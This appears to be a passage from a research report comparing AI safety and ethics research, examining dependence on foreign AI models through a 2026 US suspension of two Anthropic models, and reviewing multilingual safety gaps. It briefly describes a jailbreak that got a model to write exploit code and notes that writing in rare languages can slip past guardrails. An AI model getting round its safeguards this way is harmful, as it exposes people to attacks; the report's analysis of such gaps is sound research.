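The 11% in the last row is the share of safety papers whose abstracts mention direct social harm, meaning harm to people or groups, in at least one sentence. Catastrophic risk alone did not count, and neither did a general reference to "harmful content", so a paper on stopping a model from helping someone start a pandemic could count as mentioning no social harm. The 11% therefore does not measure how many safety researchers are trying to protect people. The share hardly changed as the field grew, but it varied by topic. It was 2% for interpretability, 22% for red-teaming and 46% for the 13 papers on auditing and third-party evaluation.

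### How much of the gap comes from the definitions

Silva and Oduro define ethics as research on harm to people, so ethics papers were bound to mention such harm more often than safety papers. Their rules also classified most work on privacy and on social bias in language models as ethics. They acknowledge this and say they chose a narrow definition of safety because AI companies use it when deciding which risks require action.

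A different definition would have produced a very different set of safety papers. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) uses a broader definition that includes robustness and all work on explaining models. Silva and Oduro compared the two studies on 4,317 shared papers. They had classed as ethics 81% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller called ethics, but had classed as safety only 27% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller called safety. They had put most of the other 73% under reliability or general machine learning.

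Silva and Oduro therefore added three measures that they consider independent of the classes. The first is how often safety papers discuss race. Eight of the 2,182 do, and none names Black or African-diaspora communities. This measure is less independent than they suggest, because their rules would usually class a paper on a chatbot's racial bias as ethics, which would exclude it from the count.

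The other two measures are better. Of 254 papers that dealt substantially with race, only 3 used safety terms to describe the harm. Of the same 254, 139 appeared at the three small ethics conferences and 30 at the four big machine-learning conferences. Some of these papers found that safety techniques had caused the harm. Alignment training and filters for toxic language, for instance, had disadvantaged speakers of African American English, yet the researchers presented even this work as ethics.

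Silva and Oduro interpret the pattern using the philosopher Sylvia Wynter's argument that Western thought treats the white middle-class man as if he represented all of humanity. They conclude that whether researchers speak of catastrophe or of bias depends on who is harmed, not on how severe the harm is. Their counts are consistent with that conclusion but don't establish it. More than a third of safety abstracts describe no harm, and Silva and Oduro do not report how often safety papers name other communities. Safety papers may rarely mention Black people because they rarely discuss people at all. The study also measures race rather than region. A paper on African American English concerns the United States, while a paper on clinics in Rwanda might never mention race.

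To check the sorting, Silva and Oduro had a second model, Google's Gemma, repeat both passes on samples of the papers. The two models agreed on 98% of decisions about which papers to keep. They agreed on 85% of decisions about whether an abstract mentioned social harm, and on the same share about whether safety or ethics was central to a paper. But most papers were judged to meet the centrality test, so the models would often have agreed on it by chance. On a scale that corrects for this, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.70 on social harm but only 0.46 on centrality.

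One of the two authors then judged 131 disagreements between the models and sided with the original one in 96. Nobody checked the papers both models agreed on, so any shared mistakes remain. The exact number of safety papers is therefore uncertain, but sorting errors are unlikely to explain a difference as large as 11% against 78%.

### Surveillance, data work and the Global South

Silva and Oduro also gave each paper a main topic. Of the topics relevant here, labour and data work had 58 papers, Global South and decolonial perspectives had 42, and surveillance and policing had 27. All of these count as ethics papers, and together they make up only 3% of ethics papers and less than 0.2% of all papers the ten conferences accepted. Neither the safety list nor the ethics list has a topic for dependence on foreign models.

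These counts are probably too low. Each paper has only one main topic, so a study of facial recognition that focuses on its unequal error rates might appear under fairness. Journals, workshops and regional conferences are also missing. Even so, the figures weaken the assumption that ethics researchers are already covering whatever safety researchers leave out. At these conferences, at least, ethics mostly means fairness and privacy, which account for nearly two thirds of its papers. (Whether lawyers, sociologists and human rights groups fill the gap is a question for a later section.)

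The division of topics looks similar when the count includes preprints. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,775 papers from two ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers, including preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. Facial recognition, algorithmic management of workers and data collection without consent appeared almost exclusively in the ethics papers. So did people's inability to challenge an automated decision, which is the redress part of a threat model. Safety researchers almost never used participatory methods, in which the people affected help to design the work. Topics almost exclusive to the safety papers included outsiders tampering with an AI system's reward signals, AI systems colluding with one another, and systems improving themselves.

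Researchers in both fields worry about models nobody can explain, misleading benchmarks, undisclosed training data, malicious use and weak international coordination. Researchers who want to bring regional concerns into safety work might start with benchmarks, since both fields already accept that a test can measure the wrong thing.

### How separate are the two fields?

If safety and ethics researchers often worked together, it would matter less which of them studied surveillance or data work. Roytburg and Miller tested whether they do, using 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences. They labelled authors by the keywords in their papers and drew a network linking people who had written a paper together. They used only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

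Their main result is that 83.1% of the lines join two researchers from the same field. They call this figure "homophily", the term for people's tendency to associate with others like themselves. Their other figures imply that about 47 of every 100 lines join two safety researchers, 36 join two ethics researchers and 17 cross between the fields. If the same people had chosen their co-authors at random, about half the lines would have crossed.

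The divide is real, but the 83.1% figure probably exaggerates it. Researchers are labelled using the same papers that link them as co-authors, so writing a safety paper together moves both people towards the safety label. Also, 51% of the authors had used keywords from both fields, which looks more like evidence of overlap than of separation. Roytburg and Miller do not explain how they counted these people.

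Another of their measures suggests a smaller gap. They checked how many pairs of researchers were connected by a chain of at most five co-authorships. Among pairs with one researcher from each field, 16.9% were connected, compared with the 21.5% expected if the field labels had been random. Among pairs of ethics researchers, only 15.0% were connected, so by this measure ethics researchers are slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another.

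Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model score each paper on how far it engaged with the other field's positions and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. On both scales, 95.4% of papers scored low. This is partly to be expected, because a paper on a narrow technical problem has no need to discuss a dispute between fields. The scoring was also difficult. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored a sample themselves, their scores at first matched the model's only moderately. The match improved after they read the model's explanations and revised some of their own scores.

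### What AI companies promise to check

Frontier safety frameworks influence practice more directly than research papers do. In these documents, AI companies set out which dangers they will test for and what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. Most of the promises take an "if-then" form. For example, if a model could help a novice build a biological weapon, the company will tighten security and restrict access.

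Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), who wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, summarise the risks covered in twelve of these frameworks, in the versions current in 2025:

| Risk | Frameworks that cover it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | 11 |
| Cyberattacks or malware | 11 |
| Autonomy, self-improvement or loss of control | 9 |
| Manipulation | 3 |
| Discrimination | 2 |

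NVIDIA and Cohere are the two companies that cover discrimination. NVIDIA lists large-scale unlawful discrimination as a risk, and requires an independent committee to approve a detailed assessment when a model reaches its highest risk score. Cohere covers harm from both ordinary use and misuse, including illegal discrimination. Both are partial exceptions because they cover only illegal discrimination, which may offer little protection in a country where the law is weak.

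None of the twelve entries lists state surveillance, the treatment of data workers, dependence on foreign models or weaker protection in languages other than English. The companies' nationality does not seem to explain these omissions. Naver is South Korean and G42 is from the United Arab Emirates, but their frameworks cover much the same dangers as the American ones.

The if-then form of the promises may explain more. Before release, a company can test whether a model knows how to make a pathogen, but it can't test whether a ministry will use the model to track journalists or whether a welfare office will hear appeals. If-then promises therefore suit model risk much better than deployment risk. Companies address some deployment risks elsewhere, mainly in policies that prohibit certain uses of a model, but a risk missing from a framework will not trigger its strongest measures, such as halting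 development.

### What the International AI Safety Report covers

The *International AI Safety Report* has a better claim to represent the whole world. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, nominated members of its advisory panel, but the panel gives only technical feedback and the writers decide what to include.

The 2026 edition is limited to "emerging risks", those that arise from the most advanced capabilities, whereas the 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm. The stated aims of the change were to complement other work, including that of the UN's new scientific panel, and to concentrate on the least understood risks. Roytburg and Miller wrote that the 2025 edition largely neglected bias and fairness, a criticism that fits the 2026 edition better.

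The 2026 edition has eight sections on particular risks. Four are about misuse: criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. The others cover unreliable systems, loss of control, the labour market and human autonomy. No section is devoted to any of the four concerns this report examines closely, but all four come up in some form.

Bengio and colleagues treat language gaps mainly as a limit on what models can do. They cite a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but only 12% of those about Ethiopia. They also note that people can sometimes get around a model's safety guardrails by writing in a language that is rare in its training data.

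They observe that company frameworks emphasize unlawful surveillance less than other risks. They also warn that a few models, mostly American and Chinese, now support health care, finance and education services around the world, so a single fault could spread to all of them. This warning is about technical failure, but a government might worry just as much that a foreign company or state will deliberately cut off its access.

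The section on labour covers jobs that AI might replace, which is also a leading concern of the African researchers discussed earlier. Data workers appear in the chapter on how companies build models, where Bengio and colleagues note that data work is labour-intensive and sensitive to wages and to rules on cross-border contracting. They treat data work there as an input to AI development and do not discuss the risks to the workers.

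Bengio and colleagues warn that risks may take different forms in different countries, and they call for research on how common each risk is in different regions, especially Asia, Africa and Latin America. They estimate that in much of those three regions fewer than 10% of people use AI. Low use is a reason to expect less harm there for now from chatbots and similar tools, but it doesn't protect people from systems that others use on them, such as police cameras or automated credit scores.

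### Counting papers by where the harm falls

None of the three paper counts sorts safety papers by the region where harm would occur, which people would need to know to judge whether the field neglects the Global South. Researchers' countries are a poor substitute because they can study problems outside their own region, as when a researcher in London studies Kenyan clinics or one in Nairobi studies the inner workings of an American model.

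Such a count is feasible. Researchers could start with Silva and Oduro's 2,182 safety papers and add preprints, workshop papers and regional journals. They would need to read full texts, because abstracts often omit the country or language of a test. At ten minutes a paper, one person could read the original 2,182 in about 360 hours. Two people from different regions should read each paper separately, so that others can see how often they agree.

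The readers would record who could be harmed, where the system is used, and which languages and local conditions the authors tested. Many papers would name no place, and these would be the hardest to classify. It would be better to give them their own category and record separately where their test material came from. Counting them as Western would assume the conclusion, and counting them as global would hide that a supposedly universal test may consist of English questions about American life. Papers on dangers that threaten everyone, such as an uncontrolled AI system, should also have a separate category.

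Researchers should decide in advance what result would count against the claim that AI safety research neglects some regions. One such result could be that, among papers that name a place, each region's share of the papers roughly matches its share of the people exposed to AI systems, including people who never chose to use one. Even a large mismatch would show only that attention is uneven, not that any particular risk gets too little of it.

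## What does a country risk by depending on AI models controlled abroad?

Governments and campaigners in poorer countries often raise the issue of dependence on foreign models, but it appears in none of the twelve company frameworks and in neither of Silva and Oduro's lists of research topics. The danger of losing access altogether was largely hypothetical until the summer of 2026, when the US government ordered an American company to stop foreigners from using two of its models.

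### The suspension of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong guardrails and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer guardrails and was available only to a small group of partners for finding and repairing software weaknesses.

On 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order, an export control, as the first that the United States is known to have placed on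 a particular frontier model. It applied even to foreigners living in the United States, because American law can treat giving them access to controlled technology as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

The order cited national security but gave no details. Researchers at Amazon had found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that got past Fable 5's guardrails. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the administration feared hostile groups could do the same.

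Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process. The company argued that the jailbreak was narrow and that applying the same standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases. It later reported that every other model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could write the same exploit code. If so, the order withheld little that foreigners could not get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and stood to benefit from the result.

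On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The company also promised to cooperate with the government on future models and to report malicious activity, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The Commerce Department can reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its promises.

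Siglia, a South African start-up, was one of the affected customers. Its co-founder Dewald van Staden told TechCentral, a South African news site, that he had spent the Friday setting up new software agents that ran on Fable 5. On Sunday morning he found that all 275 of the company's agents had stopped. This is his own account, in an opinion column that doesn't say how long the stoppage lasted or what it cost his clients. Anthropic's other models kept working, so he could presumably have moved the agents to one of them. The National Law Review advised companies to check for systems that switch automatically to the newest model, since these can fail even if nobody chose to rely on that model.

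Yasmine Abdillahi, writing for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, notes that few institutions could have come to depend on models that were only days old. The order was not aimed at Africa, and Americans lost access too. The case proves that one government can cut off a model within hours, without notice or appeal. It is still unknown how much a cutoff would harm a hospital that had relied on such a model for years.

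### Harm without a cut-off

A supplier can also give foreign customers a worse product. In the 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition, so American companies sold deliberately weakened security products abroad or left foreign markets. Abdillahi thinks AI could develop the same two tiers. This happened for a few days in June, when American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 but their foreign counterparts still didn't have it. A weaker version could be harder to deal with than a cut-off, because a clinic, for example, may not notice that its chatbot has become less accurate.

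The terms of use and the limits built into a model can change too. Anthropic's new filter refuses more harmless coding requests than the old one, so programmers in Nairobi now use a tool that a foreign company and its government adjusted between themselves. According to Bove, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Chinese developers must follow the political content rules described earlier, so a school system that adopts a Chinese model may also adopt those limits.

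Dependence also exposes a country's data. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and it has promised to report malicious activity to the US government. Both measures have a clear safety purpose, but a ministry that types draft laws or patient records into the model leaves them with a company subject to another state's authority. Nothing about the June episode suggests that the US government obtained a foreign ministry's data. Chinese online services carry a similar risk, and foreign-built surveillance systems carry it more directly.

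Finally, most countries have no public body that can test the models their people use. US officials and Britain's AI Security Institute tested Fable 5's guardrails before its release, and Anthropic has since promised the US government earlier access to future models. A regulator in Accra has to take the results on trust, including for questions that the testers had little reason to ask, such as how the model handles prescriptions in Twi. (The same lack of access is a barrier to research.)

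### Who gets the cyber tools

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to its model Claude Mythos Preview so they could find weaknesses in their software before attackers did. They found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*. The company then extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* names 14 of these countries. None are in Africa or Latin America, and India is the only one usually considered part of the Global South. Even the partners lost access to Mythos 5 in June, which frustrated the cybersecurity industry, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026).

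Countries outside the programme still benefit from it. When a partner in Tokyo finds a flaw in widely used software, a bank in Lusaka is safer once it installs the patch. The bank gets no such help with a payment system that a local firm built and no partner has examined. Delays in patching also add risk, because a published patch can show attackers where the flaw was. *Banking sector buckles up to tackle rising cybersecurity risks from Mythos* (Das and Panda, 2026) describes Indian banks running on old systems that take time and money to upgrade. It also cites a warning from the International Monetary Fund that AI makes attackers more likely to exploit weaknesses in many institutions at once.

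Attackers don't need to be granted access to a closed model, because they can use open-weight ones. In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. The same month, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that such models trail the best closed ones by six to seven months. If the estimate holds, defenders have roughly half a year with a new closed model before anyone can download an equivalent. That delay is as good a reason to let more of the world's defenders use a dangerous model during those months as it is to restrict the model at first. *Anthropic ย้ำรัฐต้องมีกฎคุมเอไอ หวั่นภัยไซเบอร์กระทบความเชื่อมั่นระบบการเงิน* (2026), a Thai report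 by bangkokbiznews on Anthropic's call for binding AI rules, includes unequal access to defensive tools among the dangers to banks.

### China's proposed export limits

China is the obvious alternative supplier, but its government has begun to treat advanced models similarly. In July 2026, three unnamed people said officials had met with companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance and discussed limiting foreigners' access to the best Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*.

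On 16 October, China followed with a formal proposal to add 23 AI technologies to its list of controlled exports. The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent attacks on critical infrastructure and keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Commercial motives probably matter too, since ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) interprets the controls on frontier models mainly as a way to protect intellectual property.

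By ChinaTalk's account, a company would need a licence to export the weights or other core technology of a model that meets any one of three conditions:

- Its training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. No released Chinese model had reached this level by 20 October, and the largest were at about a fifth of it.
- It has at least two trillion parameters. Four Chinese models did, including Moonshot's Kimi K3.
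- It ranks in the world's top ten for performance, usage, safety or some similar measure. The draft doesn't name a ranking, so officials would have a lot of discretion.

The draft leaves out use through an API, the online connection by which one company's software calls another's model, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) notes. In that respect it is almost the reverse of the American order:

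| | US order, June 2026 | Chinese draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main target | Foreigners' use of two named models | Export of weights and core technology above set thresholds |
| Use over the internet | Stopped | Still allowed for most services |
| Copies already public | None, as both models were closed | Exempt |
| Position in early December 2026 | Lifted, but the government can reimpose it | Still a proposal, with temporary registration in force |

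Downloadable models give a country a more secure supply than online access does, because a provider can end online access at any time but nobody can recall a model that someone has already downloaded. China's draft would preserve online access but put downloadable models under licence. Exports of open-source AI could still qualify for automatic licences, so the effect depends on how officials apply the rules.

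So far, the draft has not cut off anyone's access. Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026) says state media reported that the two companies could take their models abroad, and that an account linked to the state broadcaster said AI companies could carry on business as usual. The consultation ended on 15 November, and on 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the rules as a proposal. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that companies must meanwhile register exports of the listed technologies, although it is unsettled which activities count.

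Among Chinese companies, Alibaba unveiled its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, while Moonshot's newest model is still available to download. Thorbecke concludes in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is showing it could stop the release of open models but has not yet done so.

### What the remedies cost

Open-weight models are the most direct protection against a cut-off, and they are no longer much worse than closed ones. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best public closed models by about three months. The best American open-weight model, from Amazon, trailed by about six. A government that runs an open-weight model itself also keeps its data in the country and can test the model as it likes.

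Running a separate copy of a model requires scarce chips, reliable electricity and people who can maintain the system. Whoever runs the copy must also repair its faults. In the invented example, the district without doctors ran its own copy of the chatbot, so the company's repair never reached it. Future supply is also uncertain, and *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) warns Indian businesses that build on Chinese models about this risk.

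Using several suppliers is cheaper, but it helps only if no single event can stop them all. In June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the US government's request, so a company that used Anthropic and OpenAI to back each other up was less protected than it thought. Thomas Vallianeth, an Indian lawyer, told Business Standard that companies should choose models from different regions and negotiate contracts that allow for political disruption. For most countries, that means adding a Chinese supplier to an American one. Abdillahi describes this as a choice between two foreign dependencies, and the Chinese option comes with past allegations of hidden access to Chinese-built infrastructure.

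Some governments could require foreign companies to run their models in local data centres. This would keep services running if an undersea cable broke, but might not protect them from an export order. US export law generally applies to the technology and the company, so the government can put pressure on an American parent company wherever its servers are. Under the Chinese draft, deploying a covered model abroad would also count as an export, although a Chinese company that uses its own foreign servers might get an automatic licence. Local hosting rules also make small markets less attractive to foreign companies, so a health service could wait longer for a useful tool.

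A national or regional model would give more control over languages and political limits. All 54 states that endorsed the African Declaration on Artificial Intelligence in April 2025 named computing power as a priority. Abdillahi estimates that building this capacity could take five to ten years. Even then, the model would probably run on foreign chips, which the United States controlled long before it controlled any model. A domestic model may also give little extra protection to citizens who most fear their own government.

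Abdillahi considers joint bargaining the most urgent remedy, because African governments could start on it now. She points to the 1990s, when the European Union negotiated as a bloc and got the encryption rules loosened for its members first. But she also credits open-source software and commercial demand with ending those controls, so the precedent doesn't show that bargaining alone would have worked. The 2026 suspension lasted 19 days, and African Union members would have struggled to agree on a position in that time. They could achieve more by negotiating terms in advance, such as a notice period for hospitals or places for African banks in the next programme like Glasswing.

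What they could offer in return is less clear. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) advises governments to secure a part of the AI supply chain that the leading countries can't do without, but few poor countries have one.

### Adapt and diversify, or build?

In 2026 the World Bank advised developing countries to adapt existing AI to their own needs and diversify their suppliers. Advocates of AI sovereignty want more independence than that. TechCentral columnist Fanie van Rooyen wants South Africa to invest heavily in open models that no foreign government can switch off and to treat advanced chips as a strategic national asset. Some European lawmakers called the US government's power over the models a "kill switch" and said it was a reason for Europe to secure its own AI. Ashish Tandon, who runs the Indian company Indusface, said critical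 sectors should never depend on "borrowed technology with no indigenous fallback".

These positions are closer than they sound. Tandon is asking for a fallback, and a fallback doesn't have to be the main system. The invented district without doctors can show why this matters. Suppose that its chatbot prevents 200 serious injuries a year and causes 90, a net gain of 110. A 19-day suspension would cost the district about 6 of those 110. Now suppose that an open-weight substitute makes 20% more dangerous errors:

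| The district's choice | Injuries added by that choice in a year with one 19-day suspension |
|---|---|
| Keep the foreign model, with no backup | About 6 |
| Use the substitute all year | 18 |
| Use the substitute only during the suspension | About 1 |

With these numbers, a full switch would beat having no backup only if suspensions lasted more than about 60 days a year. Keeping a backup ready is better than either. The calculation leaves out the cost of maintaining the backup and the possibility that a foreign government could win concessions merely by threatening a suspension.

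The World Bank's advice therefore looks sound for most uses, as long as substitutes stay nearly as good as the best models. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call the difference in quality the "frontier premium". In their most worrying scenario, progress is fast, the premium is large, and the US government sharply restricts the best systems on security grounds. Diversifying would then help much less, because every available alternative would be far behind. Substitutes currently lag the best models by about three months on general tasks, which favours diversifying. For cyber tools, the lag is about twice as long and being behind is more dangerous, so poorer countries have a stronger reason to demand access to those tools than to build a general chatbot.

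### Is this a safety problem?

A suspension fits the threat model used in this report because a foreign government is the source and the harm reaches customers through a company. But it can happen even when the AI works properly. A country that imports all its gas or wheat faces the same danger, and specialists in trade and national security know more about it than machine-learning researchers do. Law firms and think tanks also responded to the June order within days or weeks. Safety papers don't cover dependence, but that is weak evidence that nobody studies it.

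Other parts of the problem do belong to AI safety. If no one in a country can test a model, its faults may go unnoticed there. Unequal access to cyber tools changes how much damage a capable model does, and to whom. Safety researchers could also find out which public services would fail if a given model became unavailable, and whether a substitute would make new mistakes in local use. A ministry needs this information to choose a sensible backup.

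Safety and sovereignty can also conflict. Somebody needs to be able to withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous, and the US government claimed to be using that power in June. A country that runs its own copy can keep using the model whether or not the withdrawal is justified. Countries that only buy AI have no process that gives their governments notice of a withdrawal, the evidence for it and a chance to object. Such a process would make some abuses less likely without removing the power to withdraw dangerous models.

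### Gradual disempowerment and older worries about dependency

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, gives a different reason to treat dependence as a safety problem, which is that people could slowly lose influence over society. It argues that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on. This need gives people influence even where their formal rights are weak, since workers can strike and soldiers can refuse to fire. As AI becomes better and cheaper at these jobs, organisations that keep relying on people will tend to lose to those that don't, and people will lose influence as they become less necessary. These losses could reinforce each other. For example, companies that no longer need workers could use their wealth to change the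 laws that protected those workers. In the end, people might be unable to steer society or even to secure what they need to live, without there having been a single moment when they could have refused.

Latin American dependency writers argued that foreign companies and lenders gained control of an economy through many separate deals, and that local elites often profited from them. Each deal could make sense by itself, as buying a good foreign chatbot does now. A country's influence also depends on others needing its labour, raw materials or customers. If AI replaces the cheap labour that poorer countries sell, as Abungu and colleagues fear, those countries will lose bargaining power just as they come to rely more on foreign models, which would be another reason to negotiate early.

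The two arguments differ over who loses and whether the loss can be reversed. In dependency theory, people in richer countries gain what those in poorer ones lose, and poorer countries can sometimes escape. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite Taiwan, whose investment in semiconductors in the early 1980s later made it hard to replace. Kulveit and colleagues fear a loss that nobody could reverse and that would eventually extend to Americans and Chinese too.

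The two worries also call for different remedies. A country could achieve AI sovereignty by building its own models, which would address the older worry about foreign control. But those models can replace clerks, soldiers and journalists as easily as foreign ones can, so the newer worry, that citizens will lose influence over their government, could remain or get worse.

Gradual disempowerment is also harder to test. The June suspension has dates and affected customers, whereas Kulveit and colleagues extrapolate from how institutions have worked in the past. Pensioners are a reasonable counterexample, because they do little paid work but have a great deal of political influence through their votes. But that influence depends on governments respecting elections, and Abungu and colleagues are concerned with countries where courts are weak and dictatorship is recent. If Kulveit and colleagues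 are right, people in those countries may lose their influence sooner than people in the countries that build the models.

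## How well do safety measures work in other languages and cultures?

If a country keeps its access to a foreign model, its users can still get less protection from the model than users in the United States do. Companies develop and test most guardrails (the training and filters meant to stop harmful output) in English. The chatbot in the invented example had the same error rate in both districts, but the rate would probably be higher in the second if patients there wrote in a language the model handled poorly.

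Some of these errors come from poor language skills. Digital Trends, reporting on Chandran's *AI Safety Is Designed in the West, and Failing Users Everywhere* (2026), gives examples from Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation has confused smallpox with syphilis and, as mentioned earlier, turned antibiotics into insecticides. In other cases, a model interprets a harmful request correctly but answers it anyway, as *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) reports for languages with less training data than English. Better language skills would prevent the Tigrinya errors, but they could make the second problem more dangerous, because a model that fails to refuse harmful requests would give clearer answers.

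### Why a guardrail learned in English may fail elsewhere

A model learns languages during pre-training from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web. Some researchers call a language low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Swahili falls below that limit, although it is one of the most widely spoken languages in Africa. Models also process text in pieces of words. These pieces come mostly from languages with plenty of text, so models break words in other languages into many small fragments, which makes the meaning harder to learn.

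After pre-training, developers teach a model which requests to refuse by showing it examples of good and bad answers, most of them in English. *The Language Barrier* (2024) reports that adding examples in low-resource languages brought little or no improvement, although the same training made models safer in high-resource languages. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies, several of which trace the problem to pre-training, since a model that barely knows a language can't learn much from examples in it.

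Developers rely heavily on transfer between languages, hoping that a model that refuses a harmful request in English will also recognise it in Hausa, which tens of millions of people speak in Nigeria and Niger. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) tests this by comparing the patterns that harmful requests produce inside a model. Within a given language, literal translations and versions rewritten for the local culture produced similar patterns, but both were only weakly connected to the patterns that mark harm in English. *MPO* (2025) reports that three models preferred safe answers to unsafe ones less strongly in lower-resource languages.

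These findings are correlations, and other research suggests that a model's representation of harm is partly shared across languages. One of the 50 studies found that refusal works in much the same way inside a model across the languages in which it has had safety training. Both findings could be true if languages share a refusal mechanism but requests in neglected languages often fail to trigger it. *Who Bridges Safety?* gives roughly this explanation.

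A weak guardrail may still pass safety tests in other languages because testers often translate their questions from English. Translation can change what a request means, and the translated test still leaves out any local dangers that the English version didn't cover.

### How much research looks beyond English?

In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (2025), Yong, Ermis and colleagues examined nearly 300 papers from the main language-processing conferences and their workshops between 2020 and 2024. They selected papers with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract and discarded the 28% unrelated to language model safety. English-only papers rose from 6 in 2020 to 118 in 2024, while papers on other languages, or on several languages, rose from 1 to 35.

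Yong and colleagues describe a growing gap between safety research on English and on other languages. The gap has grown in number of papers, but the share of papers covering other languages was higher in 2024 (23%) than in 2020 (about 14%). The stronger evidence of neglect is how little study most of these languages receive. English appears almost ten times as often as Chinese, the next most studied language, and smaller languages mostly appear in papers that test many at once. Afrikaans, for example, appears in only one paper, which covers about 30 languages. Half of the English-only papers don't mention that they study English.

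Safety datasets are also skewed toward English. A survey by Röttger and colleagues, cited in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026), found that 113 of 144 were only in English. Lemofouet and colleagues found that African languages have fewer safety tests than languages from other regions, such as South-East Asia. Their drop from about 1,500 records to 50 studies is less useful as evidence of a gap, because many of the records were duplicates or off topic. They also included only studies written in English, so they would have missed research published in Chinese or Portuguese, for example.

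Few companies described multilingual safety work in their own reports, either. Yong and colleagues found that, of 24 top-ranking models with a published technical report, 20 supported many languages, but developers described multilingual safety training and red-teaming for only 5.

An average across languages can also hide poor safety in one of them. In older results that Yong and colleagues reanalysed, ChatGPT averaged 86 out of 100 for harmlessness across ten languages, and Google's PaLM-2 averaged 82. In Bengali, however, ChatGPT scored only 63, while PaLM-2 scored 78. Vicuna, an open-weight model, averaged 69 but scored 18 in Bengali.

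### An audit of Hausa, Swahili and French

A dataset that includes a language may still contain very little useful material in that language. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) examined 20 datasets for this problem, using Hausa, Swahili and French to represent low-, medium- and high-resource languages. It assessed each language within a dataset separately, as a "slice", which gave 25 slices (7 in Hausa, 10 in Swahili and 8 in French).

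Onuoha and colleagues filled in a form with 31 fields for every slice. The fields cover who wrote the material, whether native speakers reviewed it, how much there is, which harms it covers and whether others may use it. They checked the answers against the dataset's paper, then its web page, then any released files. They then looked for six kinds of gap and rated each as absent, mild, moderate or severe.

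Opening the dataset files revealed problems that an abstract would not show. Only 300 of the 986 Hausa prompts described for one dataset have been released. Another Hausa dataset is described as having 17,150 labelled tweets, but its data folder does not exist. Swahili has the most slices partly because four datasets draw on the same pool of tweets, so testing a model on two of them would not provide two independent tests.

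The clearest comparison comes from UbuntuGuard, a safety dataset whose makers processed Hausa and Swahili identically. They took questions that experts had written in English, had AI models turn them into policy documents and conversations, and translated the results by machine. One native speaker per language checked 20 samples. An automatic measure then scored the quality of the translations, with 70 as the pass mark:

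| | Hausa | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Policy documents | 66.4 | 93.3 |
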